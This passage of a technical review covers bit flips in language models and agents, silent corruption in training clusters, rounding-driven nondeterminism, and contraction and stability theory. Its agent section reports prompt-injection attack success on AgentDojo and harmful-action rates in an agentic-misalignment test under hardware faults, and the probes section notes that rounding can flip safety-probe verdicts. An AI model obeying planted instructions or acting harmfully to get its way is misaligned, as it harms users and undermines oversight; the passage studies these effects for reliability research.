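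The average losses are small because most flips have no effect, though a few cause large losses. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an intermediate value while Phi was processing a BoolQ prompt, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 62.8 percent. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so this 21.2-point loss would lower the average by 1.3 points. The measured loss for random flips of this kind was also 1.3 points, so this one bit can account for all of it. For flips of the other 15 bits, they report accuracies from 80.5 to 92.9 percent. They do not explain why the highest figure is well above the model's accuracy without faults, so differences among those bits deserve little trust.

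Deliberately chosen bit flips do more harm than random ones, as Wu, Wang and Grama note in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024).

Accuracy also depended on where the fault was. Phi has 32 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and two larger layers that expand each token's vector and then compress it. On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 percent with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.2 and 80.4 percent with a fault in one of the last three. A fault near the end passes through fewer layers that can dampen it before it reaches the model's output scores.

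Within the last block, the compressing layer was the most sensitive in all three models, and faults there reduced accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points. The expanding layer was the least sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers and compression concentrates it. This explanation fits the earlier result that spreading a computation over many neurons makes each fault less harmful, but they inferred the explanation from the pattern in three similar models and did not test it separately.

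Flips in the KV cache lowered ARC scores by less than one point on average, but the effect varied widely between layers. Phi scored 82.5 percent with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.3 percent with faults in layer 9. The effect also depended on the token. In one mathematics problem, faults at most points in the answer had almost no effect, but faults at two points lowered accuracy by up to 10 percent. Huang and colleagues think these are tokens such as the numbers in a calculation.

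In a further experiment, flipped weights did less harm in a mixture-of-experts version of Phi than in the ordinary version, because only 20 to 30 percent of the experts were active and faults in the others had no effect. In another, 8-bit and similar integer formats recovered best, followed by float16, the standard 32-bit format and finally bf16. Although bf16 and float16 both use 16 bits, bf16 does much worse because it uses more of them for the exponent.

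Error correction normally repairs single flips in memory, so Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi's average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 65.5 percent without faults, 64.0 percent with one flipped bit and 61.9 percent with two.

### Faults in an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can therefore notice a mistake and correct it, but it can also act on the mistake.

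Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, compared more than 2,400 normal agent runs with more than 4,300 faulted ones, 6,814 in total. For each faulted run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, and the weight stayed wrong until the run ended. They used three models with 27 to 30 billion weights, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and Granite 4.1, and three sets of tasks:

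- HomeBench, where the model turns requests into commands for household devices.
- AgentDojo, where the agent uses tools over several steps, and some of the data it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker.
- Agentic Misalignment, where the agent has an opportunity to do something harmful to get its way.

Only AgentDojo gives the agent several turns to correct itself. Some faults led to malformed tool calls, which the tool can't carry out. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 percent of runs with such a call. They either noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, or compared the call with the tool's description and fixed it. Rubey and colleagues give no rate of malformed calls for normal runs, so it is unclear how many the faults caused.

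Other faults made the model repeat a single token until it reached its length limit. This happened in 1.3 to 11.3 percent of faulted runs. No agent recovered, partly because AgentDojo ends the test when a turn contains no valid action.

On HomeBench, the accuracy of Qwen3.6 fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent, while its average output grew by 51.3 percent, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Most runs became only slightly longer. Across the three sets of tasks, runs that repeated endlessly accounted for 96 percent of the extra tokens. An operator who pays for computing time might therefore notice the higher bill before the drop in accuracy.

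Some outputs gave no outward sign of a fault. The agent wrote fluently and called its tools in the correct format, but misread a number, changed a bank transaction without reason or sent a report to the wrong person. A check of an action's format alone would miss all of these errors.

On average, the faults had little effect on how often the planted instructions in AgentDojo misled the agent. Among runs where the agent did the user's task correctly, the attack succeeded 32.7 percent of the time with the normal Qwen3.6 and 32.5 percent with the faulted versions. The rate changed by less than two percentage points for the other two models.

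A single fault can have very different effects from the average fault. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had made Qwen3.6 follow a planted instruction and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. It completed about as many of the users' tasks as the undamaged model (58 percent compared with 56 percent), but attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. In tasks involving the messaging program Slack, the attack success rate rose from 57 to 92 percent. On a test of task success alone, the damaged model would have scored slightly better than the original. Because the researchers chose this fault for the harm it had already done, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

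In Agentic Misalignment, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3 to 42.2 percent for Qwen3.6 but fell slightly for the other two models. The rates for normal runs are all multiples of one eighteenth, so each may come from as few as 18 runs. Rubey and colleagues caution that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. This caveat applies most to the small differences in behaviour and least to the runaway repetitions.

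### Silent corruption in large training runs

Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, so even very rare faults occur regularly. Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance's training runs for 35 million GPU hours and confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption, which they traced to 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU hours, or more than 200 years of running a single GPU. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs reaches that total in about eight days.

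Other companies report similar rates. According to Zheng and colleagues, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed 1.4 percent of the failures to silent corruption, which is also about one case every eight days. Google reported one every one to two weeks. The companies did not count quite the same thing, however. Meta counted corruption that interrupted training, whereas only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure. ByteDance's true rate may be higher, since its monitoring checked some computations only by sampling and missed at least one more faulty GPU. The number of incidents it detected fell from 13 in the first half of the study to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

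*LLM-PRISM* points out that most earlier research on faults in deep learning considered transient ones. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in ByteDance's clusters, and every one recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days. One GPU passed all its tests after a restart and corrupted data again a month later. These incidents don't fit the usual explanation of a stray particle hitting a healthy chip, but 18 are too few to rule out transient corruption at a lower rate.

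The wrong values were often large. One GPU repeatedly ran a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. It usually returned the right result, but occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. When the same GPU trained a small language model 50 times, only one run went wrong. GPUs constantly combine their results during training, so a single wrong number can quickly reach the whole cluster. In a run on about 10,000 GPUs, one incident caused sudden jumps in the loss and in the size of the weight updates.

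Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe some corruption that looks like harmless numerical noise and some that makes training stall or diverge. The size of the initial error is a poor predictor of the final damage, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates (*TrainSDC*, 2026).

Even when corruption becomes visible, it is easy to mistake for a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model in which a GPU wrongly recorded which tokens should go to which expert. The program crashed a few steps later with an error about mismatched data sizes, at a line of code that was correct. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same step in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

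## Rounding differences and how they change generated text

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even when no hardware is faulty. One reason is random sampling of tokens, but rounding can also change the text under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Because of rounding, a computer can get slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

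### The order of addition

Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 values are 2 apart, so 257 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore has no effect, while adding the two ones first does:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Float32, the standard 32-bit format, has 23 mantissa bits instead of 7, so it rounds more finely. The same problem first occurs at 16,777,216, where adding 1 leaves the number unchanged.

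For a given size of input, the usual GPU kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) add numbers in a fixed order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit every time. The article shows that a common explanation for varying outputs, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

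The size of the input varies because servers process requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end. If one core adds 256, 1 and 1 in turn, rounding after each addition can leave the total at 256, but if a second core adds the two ones first, the total is 258. Kernels usually keep running totals in float32, so real differences are much smaller. The sums for the same prompt can therefore change with the number of other people using the server.

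Rounding differences have other causes too. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a server may reuse stored values from an earlier request, which also regroups the additions. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found an attention kernel on NVIDIA's H100 GPU whose results varied between runs even when it processed one request alone. Repeated runs matched once they switched the kernel off.

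### From a small difference to a different text

A rounding difference passes through the remaining layers and shifts the scores slightly, which matters only if the top two tokens nearly tie. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, a score at step 280 changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the next lower bf16 value, and two tokens swapped places.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. In one run, the probabilities were 49.75 percent for "know" and 43.91 percent for "have". In another, they were 46.64 and 46.65 percent. The first pair corresponds to a margin of 0.125, so one bf16 step was again enough to remove it.

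Once rounding swaps one token for another, the model computes the next token from a different text, and its scores can change by far more than a rounding error. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This difference is harmless, but later ones may not be.

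Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token independently has a 0.01 percent chance of swapping, the chance that a 10,000-token answer contains no swap is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. The answer therefore has about a 63 percent chance of diverging, compared with about 10 percent for a 1,000-token answer.

Treating swaps at different tokens as independent is a simplification, because some answers contain many more near-ties than others. If one answer in ten has a 0.1 percent chance of a swap at each token and the rest have none, the average chance per token is still 0.01 percent, but only about 10 percent of 10,000-token answers diverge. Rounding errors at successive tokens are also related, because the model reuses stored values from earlier tokens.

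The rate of divergence varies widely. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three models with 4 to 8 billion weights running in bf16. The first token changed for 2.1 percent of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs had diverged for 25 percent, or roughly 1.4 percent per token. In contrast, none of the 1,000 Feynman answers diverged in the first 102 tokens. Khatri gave the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, which may have produced more near-ties.

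### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used greedy decoding and repeated the tests in bf16, float16 and float32. The table shows the standard deviation across the set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

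| Model | Accuracy (points): bf16 | float16 | float32 | Length (tokens): bf16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which partly explains why the length of the reasoning models' outputs varied so much more. Accuracy varied widely mainly because the test is small. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model in bf16 was 1.04 points. The text of more than 90 percent of the MATH500 answers still diverged in bf16,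 compared with 2.2 percent in float32.

Yuan and colleagues also drew tokens at random and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem. In bf16, the reasoning models' averages varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.7 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision. But with 480 random attempts, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, so the results are weak evidence that rounding adds to the variation.

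Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, solved 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Quantization can also change individual answers with little effect on the average. Qi and colleagues found that changing the shape of the batch led an agent to make a different function call on 2 of 188 requests.

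### Probes that read internal values

Some developers monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that use its internal values to detect things such as deception or harmful requests. Engineers normally train a probe with one batch size and number format, but the server may use others. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognize positive film reviews or spam messages, then compared each probe's classifications of the same inputs across three batch sizes (4, 8 and 16) and the three number formats.

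When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8 percent changed, almost entirely because the text had changed. The rate was 12.9 percent where the two runs had produced different tokens and 0.15 percent where they had produced the same ones. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts.

Rounding differences change a probe's verdict less often than they change the next token. Using a different batch size in bf16 changed 0.14 percent of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1 percent of first tokens. Khatri attributes this to the probe's larger margin, since it separates two well-spaced classes, while the model chooses among about 100,000 tokens and the top two often nearly tie.

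Most of the changed verdicts did not show up in average accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 points at the twentieth token because changes from right to wrong nearly cancelled changes from wrong to right. The tests used small batches and easy tasks. Safety probes often have to separate much more similar cases, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to rounding differences.

### Higher precision

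Float32 steps are 65,536 times finer than bf16 steps. If near-ties of every small size are about equally common, the chance that rounding swaps the top two tokens is proportional to the size of the rounding error. Khatri's results roughly fit this rule. In float16, whose steps are 8 times finer than bf16's, a different batch size changed the output within the first 20 tokens for 3.6 percent of inputs, about a seventh of the share in bf16.

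Higher precision makes divergence rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues report that float32 doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts each one to float32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged with it. Float16 uses no more memory than bf16, but in Khatri's tests Gemma-3-4B produced internal values too large for the format, and its scores became undefined.

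### Kernels that ignore the batch size

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve sums. The simplest method for matrix multiplication is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20 percent.

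Attention is harder because it sums contributions from all earlier tokens, which takes a single core too long when the text is long. Ordinary kernels split the tokens into as many equal parts as they need to occupy the GPU, so the boundaries depend on the batch. The new kernel fixes the size of each part instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

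SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. That mode is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, and vLLM users also have to switch theirs on. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs or later as a requirement, but vLLM has since added support for older NVIDIA GPUs and for AMD and Intel processors. Support for Huawei's Ascend processors is still in beta, according to vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance*.

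The most likely reason operators leave these modes off is that they are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which one request for reproducible output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that the time per output token was 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM's. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

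Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, tunes the few settings that control this switching for the expected traffic and keeps them fixed. It was 8 to 11 percent slower than an ordinary server on average, but it could take four times as long if the settings were tuned for the wrong traffic than if they were tuned for the right traffic.

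Another approach keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batch with dummy entries so that its shape never changes. *CoRun* (2026) does this, and so does one version of Qi and colleagues' system, which took less than 1 percent longer to run than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard software library. Its guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size.

### Whether identical outputs are worth the cost

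Thinking Machines Lab treats varying outputs as a bug that engineers should fix. When outputs are reproducible, a developer who changes a model and gets a different answer knows that the change to the model caused it. An auditor can also rerun a request to check that a company's server produced the recorded answer. But the auditor needs the same type of GPU, software version and kernel settings, because batch-invariant kernels can still give different results when any of these differ.

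In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers while another recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights, and rounding makes the two sets of probabilities differ. Xin and colleagues repeated a bf16 training recipe already known to be unstable. The average reward collapsed from 0.73 to 0.44 with ordinary kernels but reached 0.84 when both programs used identical arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab also saw a collapse, which either identical arithmetic or a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented.

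Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a single fixed output hides the range of texts a language model could produce. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 percent of randomly drawn answers. A greedy answer may never reveal this, while 300 random answers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous one. They also argue that reasoning methods that compare several sampled solutions work worse when every solution is the same. They would rather have servers keep the probabilities and general meaning of different answers stable, but accept that identical outputs are very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

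Most of these objections apply to greedy decoding and single-answer tests, not to batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode can also draw tokens at random from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. A tester can use 300 seeds to get 300 varied answers and later reproduce any of them exactly. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling because it changes the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so it would rarely produce an answer that has a 1 percent probability.

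The remaining disagreement is about speed. A server that runs at half speed is acceptable for a test suite or an audit, but probably not for a public chatbot. If the slowdown stays at about 10 percent outside Xin and colleagues' own tests, speed will be a much weaker objection.

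## Convergence: when errors die out and when they grow

A repeated computation converges if its results settle towards a fixed value. When a program repeatedly runs a network on its own output, convergence determines whether an error fades or grows. When a fault disturbs training, convergence determines whether the weights return to where they were heading. Researchers also use similar mathematics to bound how much a trained network can depend on any single training example. Convergence during training does not guarantee that the network will tolerate small changes to its inputs.

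### Repeating a contraction

A contraction is a map with a Lipschitz constant L below 1, so it brings any two points closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction F has exactly one fixed point x*, where F(x*) = x*, and that repeating F from any starting point x₀ approaches it:

‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ L^k · ‖x₀ − x*‖.

The theorem only requires F to contract on a closed set that F maps into itself. *Lock-in EP* (2026), a paper on how to train hardware built from oscillators, uses this form. Its network contracts as long as the signal reaching every oscillator stays strong enough relative to the connections between layers.

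Now suppose that each pass also adds an error of at most e, and let E_k be the total error after k passes. The next pass multiplies the old error by at most L and adds the new one, so E_(k+1) ≤ L·E_k + e. Starting from no error, this gives

E_k ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) < e/(1 − L).

The table shows what the bounds allow when e is 0.01.

| L | One error, 50 passes later | An error at every pass, after 50 passes | Limit for any number of passes |
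|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0061 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 11.6 | none |

A map that multiplies a number by L reaches these values. With other maps, an error may shrink even when L is above 1, because it may lie in a direction the map does not stretch.

Whether a map contracts can also depend on the norm. Suppose each pass replaces (x, y) with (0.5x + y, 0.5y). An error of 0.01 in y becomes (0.01, 0.005) after one pass, which is 12 percent longer, so the map is not a contraction in the Euclidean norm. But after ten passes the error is only about 0.0002. The map does contract, with a constant of 0.75, in a max norm where y has four times the weight of x. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) uses such weighted norms to study several models of recurrent networks.

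### Networks that run in a loop

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, by applying the same layers to the state and the next item. If this update contracts in the state for every possible item, the states of two runs on the same sequence approach each other wherever they started, and the effect of a momentary fault dies out.

*Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits* (2011) shows that small contracting circuits can form a large stable one if their connections stay within certain limits. The limits are needed because connecting contracting units can make errors grow. For example, a unit that keeps 0.9 of its own value at each step shrinks errors on its own, but two such units that each also receive 0.2 of the other's value can together multiply an error by 1.1 per step.

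Contraction shrinks the effects of past inputs at the same rate as those of errors, because both change the state in the same way. With L = 0.9, an item read 50 steps ago has at most 0.5 percent of its original effect on the state. A network that must retain information from the start of a long sequence therefore cannot contract strongly in every direction.

Hopfield networks store patterns as fixed points and complete a damaged pattern by settling into one of them. *Iterative Neural Networks with Bounded Weights* (2019) points out that a network has only one fixed point if the norms of its layers multiply to less than 1, so it cannot store several patterns. A useful Hopfield network can therefore contract around each stored pattern, but not everywhere. It then corrects small errors, but a large error can lead it to the wrong pattern.

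Language models also run in a loop when they generate text, but the theorem does not apply to the loop as a whole, because choosing a token is a discontinuous step and so has no Lipschitz constant.

### Equilibrium models

An equilibrium model, or implicit network, has no fixed number of layers. Its state is a solution of an equation such as

x = φ(Ax + Bu),

where u is the input and A and B are learned matrices. The equation may have no solution, as with x = ReLU(x + 1). Even if it has one, plain repetition may not find it. The equation x = ReLU(4 − 3x) has the solution 1, but starting from 0 and substituting repeatedly gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Moving only a quarter of the way at each step reaches 1 immediately.

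*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) proves that the solution exists and is unique under a condition weaker than contraction. In its simplest form, the condition is that each diagonal entry of A plus the absolute values of the other entries in its row must total less than 1. In addition, φ must be nondecreasing and must never stretch differences, as is true of ReLU. The example satisfies the condition because −3 is less than 1, even though each application of the map stretches differences threefold.

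A unique solution can still be very sensitive to the input. Suppose the right side of the equation has Lipschitz constant L < 1 with respect to the state and M with respect to the input. If the inputs u and u′ have solutions x and x′, then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ + M‖u − u′‖, and so ‖x − x′‖ ≤ M/(1 − L) · ‖u − u′‖.

With M = 1 and L = 0.99, the model always converges, but its state can move up to 100 times as far as its input.

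### Simulators and controllers

Some simulators feed a network's output back into it until the result stops changing. *Accelerating Dynamical System Simulations with Contracting and Physics-Projected Neural-Newton Solvers* (2021) keeps the spectral norm of every layer in such a network below 1, which guarantees a unique fixed point. This point can still be the wrong answer if the network hasn't learned the task well.

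*Wave Digital Modeling of Circuits with Multiple One-Port Nonlinearities* (Massi, Manino and Bernardini, 2024) simulates analogue audio circuits in which small neural networks stand in for components such as diodes. For each moment of sound, every component receives a signal and returns another, the simulated wiring mixes the returned signals, and the program repeats the exchange until the voltages settle. Convergence is certain if the wiring loses no energy and every component's output changes by less than its input. Standard diode models meet the condition on components, but a network trained to imitate a diode may be too steep at some inputs.

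Massi and colleagues therefore used layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 and multiplied the final output by a number below 1. Networks trained by conventional methods consistently did not meet the condition. Simulations with those networks may still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brau and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the iteration converges only if the map is a contraction.

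The program stops when the voltages change by less than a small threshold, such as 0.00001. With any such stopping rule, a small last step does not prove that the result is accurate, because the remaining distance to the fixed point can be L/(1 − L) times that step. This is 9 times at L = 0.9 and 99 times at L = 0.99.

In a control loop, the network's output changes a physical system, whose new condition becomes the next input. The network and the physical system must then contract together. Take a pole balanced on a cart, simplified to a single number, its tilt. Without control the tilt grows by 20 percent per time step, and the network subtracts a correction g:

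new tilt = 1.2 · tilt − g(tilt).

If the slope of g is always between 0.3 and 0.9, so is the slope of the whole loop. An error of up to 0.01 in every correction then shifts the tilt by less than 0.1. Limiting only the steepness of the network is not enough, because a network that always outputs zero has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, 0, but lets the pole fall.

The equilibrium that a system converges to may also move. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues consider a continuously changing system whose equilibrium depends on a setting. Differences between two runs shrink at a rate of at least c, a unit change in the setting alters the system's velocity by at most ℓ, and the setting changes by at most r per second. In the long run, the system stays within ℓr/c² of its moving equilibrium. With ℓ =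 1 and r = 0.1, this bound is 0.4 for c = 0.5 and 0.1 for c = 1. If the controller is given the setting's exact rate of change, it can compensate, and the distance shrinks to zero.

### A disturbed training run

Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single weight w and the loss (a/2)w², the slope is aw, so a step of size α turns w into (1 − αa)w. Training therefore repeats a map with Lipschitz constant |1 − αa|, and this map is a contraction if α lies between 0 and 2/a.

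For a = 10, the step size must stay below 0.2. A step size of 0.19 multiplies any disturbance by −0.9 at each step, while 0.21 multiplies it by −1.1. After 50 steps, a disturbance of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00005 with the smaller step size and grows to 1.17 with the larger one.

With several weights, the direction in which the loss curves most limits the step size, and the direction in which it curves least determines how long recovery takes. If the curvature in another direction is 0.1, a step size of 0.19 needs 36 steps to halve a disturbance there. In a completely flat direction, a disturbance never dies out, but it doesn't raise the loss either.

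*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives rules for losses of other shapes. If the curvature never exceeds β in size, one step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + αβ. If the loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, and α is at most 2/β, the distance cannot grow. If the curvature is at least some γ > 0 in every direction and α is at most 1/β, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αγ. A deep network's loss is not convex, so only the 1 + αβ bound applies, and it allows disturbances to grow.

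### How many steps an error costs

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, describe training as self-correcting when later steps remove the effect of an earlier error. They assume that each step multiplies the average distance to the final weights by at most c, where c < 1. If training starts at distance D and errors of average size d_k occur at steps 0 to T, the number of extra steps is at most

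log(1 + Δ/D) / log(1/c), where Δ = Σ c^(−k) · d_k.

Because of the factor c^(−k), an error of a given size adds more steps to training when it occurs later. With D = 1 and c = 0.9, an error of 0.01 adds less than one step if it occurs at step 10, but about 10 steps if it occurs at step 50. By step 50 the weights are about 0.005 from their target values, and the error can nearly triple that distance.

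If errors of up to e keep occurring, training may get no closer than ce/(1 − c). This is slightly less than e/(1 − L) because each step shrinks the error that enters just before it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train deep networks, computes each step from one or a few training examples and generally has no constant c below 1. On losses curved upward in every direction, errors still fade under SGD, but more slowly.

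In tests on a quadratic loss with four weights, the bound was close to the actual number of extra training steps, and some random errors shortened training by moving the weights closer to the minimum. For a linear classifier trained on MNIST, random errors added far fewer steps than the bound allowed, but errors pointing directly away from the final weights added nearly as many as the bound.

Qiao and colleagues used the theory to improve recovery from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Loading an old checkpoint after a machine fails perturbs the weights, because it undoes recent training. Their system, SCAR, restores only the weights that the failure destroyed. If the failure destroys a random quarter of the weights, the expected squared size of the perturbation is a quarter of what full restoration would cause.

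SCAR also saves fewer weights at a time but more often, choosing those that have changed most since they were last saved. When a failure destroyed half the weights, the two methods together reduced the number of repeated steps by 78 to 95 percent. The only deep network in these tests was a small one trained on MNIST. The lost weights could also be identified, whereas silent data corruption gives no sign of which weights it has changed.

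### Settling on different weights

A disturbed deep network may never return to its earlier course, because many sets of weights can have the same loss. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, with the loss (uv − 1)². The loss is zero whenever uv = 1. If a fault moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1), gradient descent with small steps ends near (1.34, 0.74). The network computes the same function as before but is more sensitive to errors in v. Raising v by 0.01 changes the product by 0.0134 instead of 0.01.

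Many different sets of weights can give a large network a similar training loss. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A network with more weights than it needs to fit its data can also reach a similar loss with a different function, which may give different outputs for new inputs.

However, a similar loss is not guaranteed. Qiao and colleagues note that a large perturbation can push the weights into a different valley of the loss, a case their bound does not cover.

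### Changing one training example

A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε if replacing any one of its training examples raises the expected loss on any possible example by at most ε. The expectation averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Hardt and colleagues prove that such an algorithm's expected loss on new data differs from its expected training loss by at most ε.

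They derive ε for SGD by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on data sets that differ in one example. Each step has probability 1/n of using the differing example, which can add up to 2αG to the distance between the weights, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights.

| Loss | Step sizes | Bound on ε after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, curvature at most β | at most 2/β | (2G²/n) × the sum of the step sizes |
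| Curvature between γ and β, with γ > 0 | constant, at most 1/β | 2G²/(γn) |
| Any shape, values from 0 to 1, curvature at most β in size | at most c/t at step t, never increasing | of the order of T^(βc/(βc+1))/n |

With 60,000 examples, G = 1 and 600,000 steps of size 0.01, the convex bound is 0.2. When the curvature is at least γ, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αγ and adds an average of 2αG/n. The formula e/(1 − L) then gives an average distance of at most 2G/(γn). Multiplying by G gives the bound on the loss, which does not grow with training time, but the theorem requires the algorithm to keep the weights within a bounded region.

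For deep networks, the proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it draws the differing example. By then the step sizes have shrunk, so the two runs have fewer and smaller steps in which to separate. The theorem doesn't cover constant step sizes, which Hardt and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

In those experiments, each network was trained twice with the same random seed, with one training example replaced in the second run. The distance between the two sets of weights grew less than proportionally to the number of steps, so the theory was too pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. The weights separated much faster when the replaced example came at the very start of training.

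The proofs do not cover momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries over part of the previous step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses that case.

Algorithmic stability compares two networks on the same input, whereas tolerance to input changes compares one network's outputs on two inputs. Neither property implies the other. An algorithm that produces the same very steep function from any training data is perfectly stable, with ε = 0. An algorithm whose classifier always outputs the label of the first training example tolerates any input change, but replacing that example can change every answer.

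Stability can even preserve a weakness, because the definition covers every possible example, including adversarial ones. If a stable algorithm tends to produce networks with a high loss on some adversarial input, replacing one training example will hardly lower that loss on average.

### Low loss with little tolerance

Training can succeed without making a network tolerant to small input changes. In the ResNet-56 from Brau and colleagues, a change of about 0.07 to one CIFAR-10 image is enough to change the network's answer. If the original answer was correct, its margin of 10.2 means that the cross-entropy loss on that image was at most ln(1 + 9e^(−10.2)), or about 0.0003, so further training could hardly reduce it. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in other ordinarily trained image networks.

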